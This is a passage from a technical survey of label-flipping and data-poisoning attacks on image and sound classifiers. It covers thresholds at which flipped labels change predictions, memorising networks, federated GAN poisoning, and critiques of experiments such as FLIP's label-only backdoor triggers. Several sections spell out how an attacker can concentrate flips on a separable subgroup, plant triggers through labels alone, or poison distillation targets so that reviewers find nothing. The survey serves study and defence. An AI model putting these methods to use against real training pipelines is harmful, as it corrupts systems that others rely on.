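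Human votes are an imperfect guide to η, because η depends on how often clean training examples that the learner can't tell apart carry each label. If a dataset's curators give every image its majority label, all the images that split people 60 to 40 in favour of cat may be labelled "cat", and η_cat for such images is then closer to 1 than to 0.6. Class sizes also affect η. Halving the number of source examples halves η_s/η_t everywhere, so ambiguous inputs from a rare class are closer to the threshold before any attack. The attacker also needs fewer flips to reach a given ρ when the source class is small.

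### Splits, swaps and third classes

An attacker who spreads the flips evenly over m target classes adds only ρη_s/m to the probability of each. A clear source input then keeps the source class as its most probable label until ρ/m exceeds 1 − ρ, or equivalently until ρ exceeds m/(m + 1). This threshold is two thirds for two target classes and 0.9 for nine. Spreading protects ambiguous inputs less. A target class t overtakes the source class when η_t/η_s > 1 − ρ(1 + 1/m), so with ρ = 0.2, nine targets and only s and t plausible, η_t has to exceed 0.4375, compared with 0.375 for a single target.

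If every class loses the same share ε of its labels, spread evenly over all the others, even ambiguous inputs are safe. The formula becomes

η̃_i = ε/(K − 1) + η_i[1 − εK/(K − 1)]

This shrinks the gaps between classes but keeps their order as long as ε is below (K − 1)/K, or 0.9 for ten classes. Zhu and colleagues prove that this *symmetric noise* is the only pattern that preserves the ideal prediction for every possible η. In simulations, they trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits with symmetric noise, and its accuracy stayed near the best possible until about 90% of the labels were wrong, then collapsed. They also prove that when every input is unambiguous, it is enough for the diagonal entry to be the largest in each row of T. One-way flips at a rate below one half meet this weaker condition, but they are not symmetric, so even a 1% flip rate changes the ideal prediction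 for some conceivable input. Whether any real inputs are that ambiguous depends on the data.

Swapping labels in both directions is a poor attack. If the attacker changes a share ρ of s to t and an equal share of t to s, then

η̃_s − η̃_t = (1 − 2ρ)(η_s − η_t)

which has the same sign as before while ρ is below one half. With unequal rates, a for s→t and b for t→s, both below one half, the target wins when η_t/η_s > (1 − 2a)/(1 − 2b). Flipping 30% one way gives a threshold of 0.4, and a further 10% in the opposite direction raises it to 0.5. Honest mistakes that run from the target class to the source class therefore partly cancel an attack.

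One-way flips can also cause confusion with a class the attacker never used as a label. Suppose an input has probabilities of 0.50 for s, 0.05 for t and 0.45 for a third class u. Flipping 20% of s labels to t turns these into 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45, so the ideal learner predicts u. In general, u beats s when η_u/η_s > 1 − ρ. Flipping shirts to coats might make a clothing classifier mistake more shirts for T-shirts, which it already tends to do. Swapping 20% of labels in both directions between s and t gives 0.41, 0.14 and 0.45, so u still wins.

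Flipping labels from s to t can also move predictions from u to t. If an input's probabilities for s, t and u are 0.30, 0.34 and 0.36, the correct prediction is u. Flipping 20% of s to t changes them to 0.24, 0.40 and 0.36, so the ideal learner predicts t. A defender therefore can't conclude from an increase in one cell of the difference matrix that the attacker flipped labels between that cell's two classes, especially if the increase is small and the inputs are ambiguous.

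### When flips cluster in one region

The thresholds assume that the attacker flips labels at random within a class, that data are unlimited, and that the learner is flexible enough to fit any pattern. An attacker has good reason to violate the first assumption by choosing which labels to flip.

If the flip rate varies with the input, the formula still holds with a local flip matrix T(x) in place of T, and the thresholds apply to the local rate. Suppose an attacker can flip 5% of all dog labels to "cat". If the attacker spreads these flips evenly, they change the ideal learner's prediction only for photos where cat is already more than 90% as probable as dog. If black dogs make up 8% of the dogs and the attacker flips only their labels, the local rate is 62.5% and the ideal learner calls every black dog a cat, even though the overall flip matrix is the same.

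An attacker who flips the labels of a share ρ of a class can get almost 2ρ of its clear inputs classified as the target class by keeping the local flip rate just above one half. Where the target is already half as probable as the source, the local rate only has to exceed a quarter, so the same number of flips can affect almost 4ρ of the class. These best cases for the attacker require a region that the learner can separate from the rest of the class, since otherwise the surrounding unflipped examples dilute the flipped ones.

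Zhu and colleagues measure the damage at each input with what they call *relative signal strength*:

M(x) = min over classes j of [max_i η̃_i(x) − η̃_j(x)] / [max_i η_i(x) − η_j(x)]

The numerator is the top class's lead over class j under the supplied labels, and the denominator is the same lead under the true probabilities. If a clear input has true probabilities of (0, 1, 0) and noisy ones of (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the lead over the first class shrinks from 1 to 0.3, so M is 0.3. M is zero where the clean and noisy ideal predictions differ.

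If the region with too little signal contains a share ε of all inputs, no method that learns only from the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below ε(K − 1)/K. For ten classes and a region with 4% of the inputs, this bound is 3.6%. It is a worst-case result, and it arises because nothing in the training labels within the region shows that the majority is wrong. Ignoring the noise achieves an excess error of at most ε plus a term that vanishes with more data, so a more sophisticated algorithm can gain little without other information, such as trusted labels. For two classes, Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, likewise found an unavoidable error proportional to the noise level.

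Honest labelling mistakes usually do much less harm than targeted flips. Zhu and colleagues studied a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled 40% of the images. They estimated that the ideal predictions under clean and noisy labels differed for at most 4% of inputs, about a tenth of the number of wrong labels. In the black-dog example, the attacker changes the prediction for 1.6 times as many inputs as flipped labels. Zhu and colleagues' estimate is rough because it depends on two fitted classifiers, but the contrast is large.

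An attacker can do harm with a flip rate below one half if the source class has few examples. For clear source inputs under one-way flips, M is 1 − 2ρ, and the vanishing term in the bound is proportional to 1/(M√n), where n is the number of training examples. Keeping that term as small as it would be with clean labels therefore takes 1/M² times as much data, about 2.8 times for ρ = 0.2 and 25 times for ρ = 0.4. The bound is a worst case, so real models may need less data.

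### Models that memorise their labels

Many neural networks don't behave like the ideal learner. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained networks until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. When they labelled 30% of the dogs in CIFAR-10's training set as cats, the network classified roughly 30% of the test dogs as cats, and other classes were largely unaffected. The ideal learner would have changed its prediction only for dogs that looked quite like cats.

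They also varied the flip rate for one class pair from 0 to 1. An ideal learner's confusion rate for that pair would jump from near zero to near one as the flip rate passed one half. The network's rate stayed close to a diagonal line, so each extra flipped label added about the same amount of confusion. In another test, they gave each class a random row in the flip matrix, which kept 50% of its labels correct and moved 20% and 30% to two other classes. The correct label was still the most common one in every class, so an ideal learner would have classified all clear inputs correctly. Instead, the network's confusion matrix on test images closely matched the flip matrix, including which entries were zero.

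Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, state a general rule that a network with enough capacity predicts class j for inputs of true class i with probability T_ij, the probability that an example of class i is labelled j in the training data. They trained a 110-layer network on half of CIFAR-10 with 70% symmetric noise and tested it on the other half, and its confusion matrix was close to T. Under the rule, about 30% of each class should be classified correctly and about 8% should go to each of the nine wrong classes. An ideal learner would instead predict the true class, because that is still the most common label, at 30% against 8% for each of the others.

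The table compares both kinds of learner on an invented test set of 1,000 photos, each with "dog" as its most likely class. η_cat is 0 for 900 of the photos, 0.20 for 60, 0.30 for 30 and 0.45 for 10. The memorising model predicts each class with probability η̃.

| Dog labels flipped to "cat" | η_cat needed for the ideal learner to predict "cat" | Photos the ideal learner calls cats | Photos the memorising model calls cats, on average |
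|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 26 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 10 | 123 |
| 20% | 0.375 | 10 | 220 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 40 | 318 |
| 40% | 0.17 | 100 | 415 |
| 60% | 0 | 1,000 | 610 |

Ambiguity helps the attacker against the ideal learner but slightly hinders the attacker against the memorising model. For the ideal learner, all the new errors come from ambiguous photos when the flip rate ρ is below one half. For the memorising model, the chance of predicting "cat" rises by ρη_dog, which is largest for clear dogs, so ambiguous pairs start with more confusion but flips add slightly less to it. Poisoning is also easier to detect in a memorising model, because flipping 5% of the dog labels adds about 49 errors per 1,000 dogs, more than twice the 20 extra errors in the earlier detection example.

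Capacity alone can't explain why a network memorises. The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of its most similar training example, has unlimited capacity and reproduces the flip matrix. Nakkiran and Bansal prove this under mild conditions. If 30% of the dogs are labelled "cat", about 30% of test dogs have one of those dogs as their nearest neighbour. But letting more neighbours vote brings the rule closer to the ideal learner. With 40% of labels flipped and only clear dogs as neighbours, the rule misclassifies 40% of test dogs using one neighbour, 32% using 5, 21% using 15 and only about 2% using 101. When more than half the labels are flipped, voting helps the attacker. At 60% flipped, the error rate rises from 60% with one neighbour to about 98% with 101.

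Several common practices have a similar averaging effect. Nakkiran and Bansal found that early in training, a network fitted few of the flipped labels and had a cleaner test confusion matrix. Regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions, had the same effect on a simpler kind of model. Voting among separately trained models, which some defences rely on, also produced behaviour much more like the ideal learner's, as expected if each model errs on a partly random selection of dogs.

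It also matters whether a network learns its features from the noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues found that a 50-layer network trained from scratch on noisy CIFAR labels lost accuracy steadily as the noise grew. When they computed image features with a network that had never seen the noisy labels and trained only a linear classifier on top, accuracy hardly fell. This method reached 95.7% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 version with 40% human errors. It should protect a model against memorising scattered flips, but not against flips that pass the local threshold in a region the features can separate.

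Another of Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments provides evidence that networks can single out such a region. They grouped CIFAR-10 into two classes, animals and objects, and labelled 30% of the cats as objects. The network misclassified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects but rarely misclassified other animals, although no label identified the cats. A simpler, fully connected network didn't confine the errors to cats, and it also couldn't reliably tell cats from dogs when trained on the true labels. An attacker can therefore target a subgroup that has no label of its own, provided the model can recognise it.

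Memorisation also makes it risky to test a model on held-out data from the same corrupted source. Chen and colleagues show that a memorising model's measured accuracy on class i of such data is T_i1² + … + T_iK², because the prediction and the supplied label are both wrong at random. For one-way flips this is (1 − ρ)² + ρ², which gives 68% for both ρ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8. On trusted labels the two models would score about 80% and 20%. *TrustNet* (2020) extends this kind of analysis to other noise patterns.

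### Flips as mixtures of classes

The rows of T describe which labels each true class receives. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (Shah and Ghosh, 2026) gives a general formula for the reverse, which true classes the examples with each label come from. The paper studies conditional GANs (networks that generate images of a requested class) trained by federated learning, but the formula describes the training data, so it applies to classifiers too.

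Suppose a share α of participants is malicious. A malicious participant relabels class i as class j with probability q_ij and gives those examples r_ij times the normal weight in training. If Π_i is the share of all data that belongs to class i, the total weight of class-i examples with label j is

m_ij = αq_ij r_ij Π_i for i ≠ j

m_ii = Π_i[(1 − α) + αq_ii r_ii]

Let P_i be the distribution of inputs in class i. The inputs that carry label j then follow the mixture

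P̃_j = ω_1j P_1 + … + ω_Kj P_K, where ω_ij = m_ij/(m_1j + … + m_Kj)

The contamination of label j, written β_j, is the share of this mixture that comes from wrong classes. For example, if the two classes are the same size and 10% of participants, each with normal weight, relabel all their dogs as cats, β_cat is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

An ideal classifier trained on the same data predicts the label j with the largest m_1j P_1(x) + … + m_Kj P_K(x). With normal weights, this is the earlier formula with T_ij = αq_ij for the wrong labels. If the attacker's participants have r times the normal weight, the classifier labels clear examples of dogs as cats when αr exceeds 1 − α. The attacker therefore needs more than a share 1/(1 + r) of the participants, which is one half for r = 1 and one sixth for r = 5.

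The formula overstates the benefit of extra weight under the training procedure that Shah and Ghosh describe. Each participant divides its loss by the sum of its weights, and the server weights participants by their number of examples. With ten equally common classes and r = 5 for dogs, the average weight is 1.4, so a relabelled dog counts about 3.6 times as much as an honest one. The attacker would need about 22% of the participants instead of 17%. Both figures assume that averaging the participants' updates works like pooling their data, which is only approximately true.

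Shah and Ghosh use the mixture to argue that targeted flips do much damage for little visible change. They measure differences between distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For a single class pair with small β, they derive

KL(P_s‖P̃_t) ≈ KL(P_s‖P_t) − βχ²

KL(P_t‖P̃_t) ≈ (β²/2)χ²

where χ² is another measure of how much the source and target classes differ. The contaminated target class moves towards the source class in proportion to β, but its distance from the true target class grows only with β². Taking the flipped examples from several source classes can reduce the visible change further, because the average of several classes may differ less from the target than each does on its own.

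This argument works only for classes that overlap, because the derivation requires P_s(x)/P_t(x) to stay within fixed limits. That requirement fails when some source inputs could never belong to the target class. If the two classes don't overlap at all, KL(P_t‖P̃_t) is −log(1 − β), which is about β for small β, so the visible change also grows in proportion to the contamination. Label flips are therefore somewhat harder to detect between ambiguous classes than between clearly distinct ones.

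The experiments support the quadratic formula only loosely. On handwritten digits, with 3 as the source and 2 as the target, the measured divergence from the true target class was 0.4 with no attack, 39.9 at β = 0.09 and 82.1 at β = 0.5. A quadratic law would predict a thirtyfold increase between the last two values, but the divergence only about doubled. The experiments support the result on overall metrics more convincingly. On CIFAR-10, with cats relabelled as dogs, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones rose only from 52.6 to 56.0 across all classes, but from 58.4 to 149.2 for the target class. Shah and Ghosh suggest that a defender who doesn't know the target would have to monitor every ordered pair, but this measure needs only one check per class.

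### Whether a better algorithm could undo the flips

If a defender knew the flip matrix, undoing one-way flips would be easy in principle:

η_s = η̃_s/(1 − ρ) and η_t = η̃_t − ρη̃_s/(1 − ρ)

Applying this correction to the scores of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45 from the third-class example recovers 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. However, ρ is unknown, and the obvious way to estimate it is with trusted labels. For some other flip matrices, a learner may fail even when it knows the matrix exactly.

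Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise*, consider the simplest kind of classifier, in which each class's score is a weighted sum of the input's features. With two classes and random flips, fast algorithms find the best such classifier. With three classes, they prove that for some flip matrices no efficient *statistical-query* algorithm can. Statistical-query algorithms use only averages over the data, never individual examples, and many standard methods fit this description. Their example is this flip matrix:

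| True class | Labelled 1 | Labelled 2 | Labelled 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The third row is the average of the other two, so an even mix of classes 1 and 2 produces the same labels as class 3. The proof arranges classes 1 and 2 in thin alternating stripes along a hidden direction. Any average over many stripes looks like class 3, so an algorithm has to find the direction before it can distinguish the stripes from class 3. The number of examples needed grows only moderately, but the computation becomes impractical.

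The problem can arise even when few labels are wrong. In a version with 100 classes, about 1% of the labels are wrong, yet no efficient statistical-query algorithm does noticeably better than random guessing. One-way flips don't create this problem, because only the source row has any weight on the source label. No mixture of other rows can equal the source row, and no mixture that includes it can equal a clean row. The hardness result therefore concerns more complicated noise than an attack on a single class pair produces.

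It also depends on an unusual arrangement of the inputs. *Polynomial-Time Robust Multiclass Linear Classification under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and Ma, 2026) shows that efficient learning is possible when the inputs follow a normal distribution, even if an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt. The algorithm learns a separate boundary for each pair of classes and combines their predictions by voting. For three classes, its error is at most a constant times the share of wrong labels, plus a small term. For K classes, the bound is roughly K^1.5 times the square root of that share. With ten classes and 1% wrong labels, this exceeds 3 even leaving out constants and logarithms. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no guarantee in that case. Bounds on overall error also allow the outcome a targeted attacker wants, in which all the errors fall on one source class.

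Adhikari and Zeng (2026), in *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers*, allow a stronger attacker, who sees the clean data and can replace both inputs and labels. They assume that the inputs form compact clusters with a wide gap between classes. Their algorithm finds the clusters, removes every example whose label differs from the majority in its cluster, and trains a linear classifier on the rest. As with the ideal learner's threshold of one half, an attacker has to win the majority in a cluster to change its label. They prove that, with wide enough gaps and enough data, the error can be made as small as desired if the attacker replaces at most 1/(4,096K²) of the examples, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes, that is one example in 409,600, so the guarantee wouldn't cover even one poisoned image in CIFAR-10's training set of 50,000.

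## Experiments that poison a single training set

The theory makes two predictions about one-way label flips. An ideal learner ignores them on clear inputs until they affect half of the source class, whereas a memorising network makes errors in proportion to the share of labels flipped. Experiments in which one party trains on a single corrupted dataset can test both predictions and show how much an attacker gains by altering images as well as labels. The results seem inconsistent at first. In one experiment, relabelling roughly half the trucks in a set of photos lowered the class's recall by 8 points. In another, relabelling about a quarter of the trucks in a set of sound recordings seemed to stop the model from recognising trucks at all.

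### Turning trucks into airplanes

Zhao and Lao designed one attack to make a classifier assign every input to one class, and another to make it misclassify a single source class without lowering accuracy on the rest. The second is harder because retraining on examples from only one class tends to shift predictions for the other classes too. Its poison therefore includes images from all classes, but only those from the source class are mislabeled.

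The truck experiment started with a network already trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained it on 1,000 images, half of them poisoned. The source class was "truck" and the wrong label was "airplane". Changing the labels alone lowered truck recall by 8.01 points. Changing the labels and also altering the images to strengthen the features of each image's own class lowered truck recall by 51.14 points, while no other class lost more than 5.27.

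The 8-point loss looks small for so much poison. If the 500 poisoned images covered the ten classes evenly, about half of the 100 or so trucks in the retraining set carried the label "airplane", and a network that memorised those labels would misclassify about half of all trucks. But this network had already learned what trucks look like from clean data, and it then made only 20 passes through the new images at a very low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). With higher learning rates, plain flips did much more damage:

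| Learning rate | Truck recall loss, labels changed only | Truck recall loss, images altered too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 4.46 points | 27.80 points |
| 0.00001 | 8.01 points | 51.14 points |
| 0.00004 | 25.51 points | 66.59 points |
| 0.0001 | 41.30 points | 65.90 points |

At the highest rate, plain flips came close to the result expected from memorisation, and the advantage of crafted images over them shrank from a factor of six to 1.6. Gentle retraining therefore protected the network fairly well against wrong labels but much less against crafted images. The damage from crafted images grew steadily with the share of images poisoned, from 7.89 points at 10% to 28.60 at 30% and 51.14 at 50%, without the sudden jump that the ideal learner would show.

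In tests of the first attack with "airplane" as the target class, it was hard to make the model classify automobiles and ships as airplanes. Zhao and Lao suggest that structural similarity between the classes may be responsible, but they don't explain how. If natural ambiguity makes a confusion easier to engineer, similarity should make it easier too. Automobiles don't look much like airplanes, so the difficulty with them fits the ambiguity hypothesis. Ships fit it less well, since photos of ships and airplanes often share a plain blue background.

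The losses from plain flips also fit the hypothesis poorly. When the experimenters relabelled images from all classes as airplanes, automobiles lost 3.87 points of recall and ships lost 15.45, close to the average of 17 for the nine classes. Deer, which hardly resemble airplanes, lost the most. The losses may depend on how securely the network recognised each class beforehand. If a class's score is usually far ahead of all the others, it would take more poison to make the network choose a different class, whichever one the attacker wants. Comparing each class's typical lead in the clean model with its losses under attack would test this.

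### A rare class of sounds

The vehicle-sound experiment by Dahme seems to contradict both predictions. Relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars changed only 0.5% of the dataset's labels, yet the classifier mistook 95.7% of the test trucks for cars. The training set contained only about 182 trucks, so 26% of them were relabelled. That share is well below the one-half threshold for clear inputs, and a memorising network would have mistaken only about a quarter of the test trucks for cars.

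Larger doses made no difference:

| Truck labels changed | Share of the 182 training trucks | Test trucks called cars |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 26% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 53% | 94.9% |
| 192 | More than all of them | 95.7% |

The last dose is impossible as stated, because it exceeds the number of trucks. Perhaps the program relabelled every truck. In that case, the model was trained with no examples labelled "truck", yet it classified no more trucks as cars than the model trained with 134 trucks still correctly labelled. This lack of increase would be expected if the clean model had already failed to recognise trucks.

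Dahme's definition of success doesn't rule that out, because it uses the poisoned model's pair confusion rate without subtracting errors the clean model also makes. The paper reports a rate of about 0% for the clean model, but without the confidence interval it gives for the other rates. The clean model's overall accuracy also makes that figure doubtful. It was only about 3 points higher than always answering "car" would give, so if the model classified every car correctly, it got only about a fifth of the other vehicles right.

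With 26% of truck labels flipped, and only trucks and cars plausible, the ideal learner changes its answer for recordings whose probability of being a car is between 0.32 and 0.50. If the clean rate really was close to zero, almost every test truck would have to fall in that narrow band to explain the result. The rarity of trucks doesn't explain much either. The flips raised the number of car labels per truck label from about 31 to 43, which would be decisive only if the model was already close to never predicting "truck".

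The test set was also small. A variant with a trigger had a success rate of 94.87%, which is 37 out of 39, so there were probably 39 test trucks, or possibly 78. The success rate was the same without the trigger. Dahme concludes that the trigger became redundant because so few clean trucks remained, but the result would be the same if the model already called nearly all trucks cars before the attack.

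It would help to know the clean model's truck recall and the recall after deleting the 48 trucks instead of relabelling them. If deleting them did nearly as much harm, the cause would be a shortage of trucks and not the false labels. Without both results, the experiment is weak evidence that 48 flipped labels can make a model stop recognising a class.

### Planting a trigger with labels alone

A backdoor attacker usually stamps the trigger on some training images and relabels them. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed that changing the labels alone can be enough. In their attack, FLIP, the trigger first appears when the attacker adds it to an input after training. In the main test, the trigger was a faint wave pattern that made a CIFAR-10 classifier label trucks as deer.

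FLIP changes only training labels, yet it can teach a network to respond to a trigger the network has never seen. It starts with a model trained on conventionally backdoored data, in which the images do carry the trigger. It then searches for labels on clean images that would push a network's parameters in nearly the same direction as the backdoored data did, and changes the labels with the strongest effect. Jha and colleagues suggest that this may work because some ordinary images influence training a little as the trigger would.

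They compared FLIP with a simple alternative that labels randomly chosen trucks "deer". They also tested a broader version of FLIP, designed to make the trigger work on images from all nine classes other than deer. The table gives the share of images with the trigger that the model classified as deer.

| Labels changed (of 50,000) | Random trucks relabelled | FLIP, trucks only | FLIP, all nine classes |
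|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.7% | 87.2% | 58.1% |
| 1,000 | 16.2% | 99.4% | 88.9% |
| 1,500 | 23.0% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| 2,500 | 42.9% | – | – |
| 5,000 | 94.9% | – | – |

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of trucks, so the random flips covered 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 100% of the class. Their success rates roughly follow those shares, as the memorisation rule predicts. The trigger probably contributes little to these rates, and the network has simply learned to classify some trucks as deer. FLIP's success rates are far higher than the rule predicts because it chooses labels for their effect on inputs that carry the trigger.

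The advantage of attacking a single source class depended on how many labels the attacker changed. With 500 changed labels, an attack on one class succeeded much more often than an attack on nine, perhaps because the same budget had to cover more varied inputs when there were nine. The gap narrowed at larger budgets. With only 150 changed labels, the attack on trucks alone succeeded less often (12.4%) than the attack on all nine classes (17.2%).

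The choice of trigger mattered even more. With 500 changed labels, small patches in the four corners of the image succeeded 99.6% of the time for trucks, but a trigger of three altered pixels succeeded only 10.8% of the time. The attacker also needs to know most of the training data. Success with the wave pattern fell to 45.2% when the attacker had 40% of the images and to 10.9% with 20%.

FLIP's 500 changed labels lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 92.38% to 91.73%, almost exactly as much as 500 random flips did. If the whole drop came from truck images, recall for trucks would fall by 6.5 points. A class-level check could detect that fall, but it would not reveal that there was a trigger.

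An even harder variant to detect targets *knowledge distillation*, in which a model learns from the probabilities that another model assigns to each class instead of from single labels. An attacker who supplies those probabilities can change each one slightly. Jha and colleagues kept at least 80% of the weight on the true class for every image and still reached 99.0% success, with 91.0% accuracy on ordinary images. Because the true class was always the most probable, a reviewer looking for mislabelled images would find none.

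### Altered images with correct labels

Attackers who can't change the labels can still cause a fixed pattern of confusions by altering the images. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) gave each CIFAR-10 class a partner class and altered the original class's training images slightly, so that an existing network mistook them for the partner. The images looked much the same to a person. If the partner of "dog" is "cat", the altered photos still show dogs and carry the label "dog", but they contain faint features that networks associate with cats.

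A new network trained on these photos learns to associate the cat features with the label "dog", so it predicts "dog" for unaltered photos of cats, which have the same features. The source class is "cat" and the target class is "dog", although the attacker altered only photos of dogs to cause this confusion. As with ordinary label flips, the harmful examples have the target label. In the experiment, the new network's confusion matrix reproduced the whole pattern of partner classes.

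No colour value changed by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255, yet the accuracy of one standard network fell from 94.6% to 7.3%, which is worse than guessing. Random noise of the same size lowered it only to 90.5%, so the content of the changes matters, not just their size. A further test, using a version of the attack without fixed partners, supports the explanation. Accuracy was 6.3% under that attack, but rose to 75.7% when the experimenters relabelled the altered images with the classes the attacker's network had assigned to them. The added features are evidently useful for recognising a class, and the attack works by attaching them to the wrong class.

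Fixed partners made a larger difference on ImageNet, where poisoning reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 1.5% with them and to 36.6% without them. Fowl and colleagues suspect that without fixed partners, the changes push most images towards a few classes. The added features would then be poor predictors of the label, and a network could ignore them.

These results come from altering every training image, which few attackers could do. When a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images were clean, accuracy recovered to 85.3%, slightly more than the 82.3% achieved by training on the clean tenth alone. By contrast, if ordinary label flips gave 90% of each class one particular wrong label, a network would easily learn that label. The difference is probably because a network can tell altered images from clean ones by their added features, so the altered images don't override what it learns from the clean ones.

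An attacker who wants to harm only some classes needs to control less of the training set. In a face-recognition test, where each person is a class, Fowl and colleagues altered only the photos of the people they wanted to hide from recognition. Accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. Training on clean photos of other people evidently doesn't preserve accuracy on a class if all its own training examples are altered.

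### Which wrong label to choose

An attacker who wants dogs misclassified, but not specifically as cats or any other class, has to choose which wrong label to use. Two simple rules give different answers. The first picks the runner-up, the wrong class to which a clean model assigns the highest probability. The second picks the label with the largest loss, on the theory that a larger loss will make training change the model more.

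The loss on label c is −log p_c, so it is largest for the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so the rules agree. With three or more, one rule picks the most likely wrong class and the other picks the least likely. For the earlier photo of a cat, the model assigns 60% to cat, 37% to dog and 3% to truck. The runner-up is "dog", with a loss of about 1.0, and the label with the largest loss is "truck", at about 3.5.

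A false label can have a larger loss and still take longer to change the prediction. If training could adjust the scores directly, training on a false label c would close the gap between the c score and the cat score at an initial rate proportional to 1 − p_c + p_cat, which is about 1.2 for "dog" and 1.6 for "truck". But the truck score starts 3 points behind the cat score, while the dog score starts only 0.5 behind. The gap for "truck" therefore closes about 1.3 times as fast at first, but it is six times as large.

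The better rule also depends on what the attacker counts as success. For example, 100 photos might be so similar that the model gives them all the same label, whichever is most common among them. Sixty are cats, 30 are dogs and 10 are trucks, and the attacker relabels cats until another label is the most common.

| | Cats relabelled "dog" (runner-up) | Cats relabelled "truck" (least likely) |
|---|---|---|
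| Flips needed | 16 | 26 |
| Cats misclassified afterwards | 60 | 60 |
| Increase in errors on all 100 photos | 30 | 50 |
| Increase in errors per flip | 1.9 | 1.9 |

An attacker who wants to ruin the class "cat" can get the same result with fewer flips by relabeling the group as the runner-up, "dog", instead of "truck". For an attacker who wants as many errors as possible, the two labels are about equally efficient, because "truck" takes more flips but "dog" makes the model classify the 30 dogs correctly.

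*Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues, 2021) compared two attacks that resemble these rules. One takes the examples a clean model is least confident about and relabels each as its second most probable class. The other divides the data into clusters, starts with the small ones, and gives just over half of each cluster's examples the rarest label in that cluster. That label is usually an unlikely one, so this attack is close to the largest-loss rule. On four datasets, including MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the cluster attack usually raised the error rate more.

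That result is weak evidence about the choice of label, because the attacks also flip different examples. The runner-up attack scatters its flips along the boundaries between classes. The cluster attack concentrates them until more than half the examples in each chosen cluster are flipped, which is the efficient strategy according to the theory of local flip rates. Tavallali and colleagues prove that, with fixed clusters, the cluster attack can cause at most two errors per flip, the same limit as in the theory. In some of the tests, the attacker also had an advantage because it found the clusters using 80% of the data, while the victim trained on 20%. A fair comparison would flip the same examples under both rules for choosing labels.

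Like the runner-up rule, FLIP changes a label to the wrong class with the highest score, but its scores come from the search for labels that plant the trigger rather than from a clean model's predictions for the image. Changing the labels with the highest scores worked much better than changing randomly selected ones. An attacker who can calculate the effect of each label has little need for either simple rule.

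### Differences between types of model

Earlier work suggested that neural networks resist label flips. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, added mislabelled copies of training images equal to 3% of the MNIST training data. This lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 1.52 points, but that of a convolutional network by only 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of attack lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network by 0.45 points and that of ResNet-18, a deeper network, by 0.16.

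The attack was weak, though. It replaced digit y with 10 − y, which turns 1s into 9s and 9s into 1s, and such two-way swaps partly cancel out. As printed, the rule also leaves 5 unchanged and turns 0 into 10, which isn't a class. Spreading the poison over all the classes weakened it further. If the same number of copies had come from a single digit, there would have been about 30 for every 100 originals of that digit. A model's resistance to this kind of poison is also a poor guide to its resistance to another. When Lu and colleagues used crafted images instead, again 3% of the data, the ranking on CIFAR-10 was reversed, with ResNet-18 losing 5.54 points and the small network 4.29.

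The same is true of simpler models. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a logistic regression model and a random forest on 8,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The first two separate classes with weighted sums of the pixel values, while the random forest takes a vote among 100 decision trees. Khan and Abusaqer either replaced up to 20% of the labels with random wrong ones, or stamped a small white square on up to 20% of the images and labelled those as class 0.

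| Model | Accuracy loss with 20% random flips, MNIST | Accuracy loss with 20% random flips, Fashion-MNIST | Lowest backdoor success rate in any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.05 points | 5.00 points | 96.7% |
| Linear SVM | 4.95 points | 6.00 points | 99.3% |
| Random forest | 0.75 points | 0.20 points | 99.2% |

The flips barely affected the random forest, probably because voting averages out scattered errors, as it does for nearest neighbours. But the forest was no safer than the linear models against the backdoor. Local flip rates can explain the difference. Random flips give each wrong class only about 2% of another class's examples, far too few to win a vote anywhere. But nearly every training example with the white square carries the target label, so any model that can detect the square will learn the false rule.

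The exact losses are uncertain because Khan and Abusaqer used only one random seed and 2,000 test images. On Fashion-MNIST, the SVM lost slightly more accuracy with 10% of labels flipped than with 20%. Khan and Abusaqer also didn't aim the flips at a particular pair of classes. If all the flips had gone from one class to another, the random forest's voting would have protected clear inputs only up to a flip rate of about one half.

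FLIP's success rate varied widely across neural networks. With 500 changed labels, it was 87.2% for ResNet-32, 49.0% for ResNet-18 and 21.4% for VGG-19, an older and much larger design. Part of this spread reflects how well the attack was prepared. Labels computed using ResNet-32 achieved 60.0% on ResNet-18, more than labels computed using ResNet-18 itself. On VGG-19, labels computed using ResNet-32 did about as well as those computed using VGG-19, so it does seem to be more resistant.

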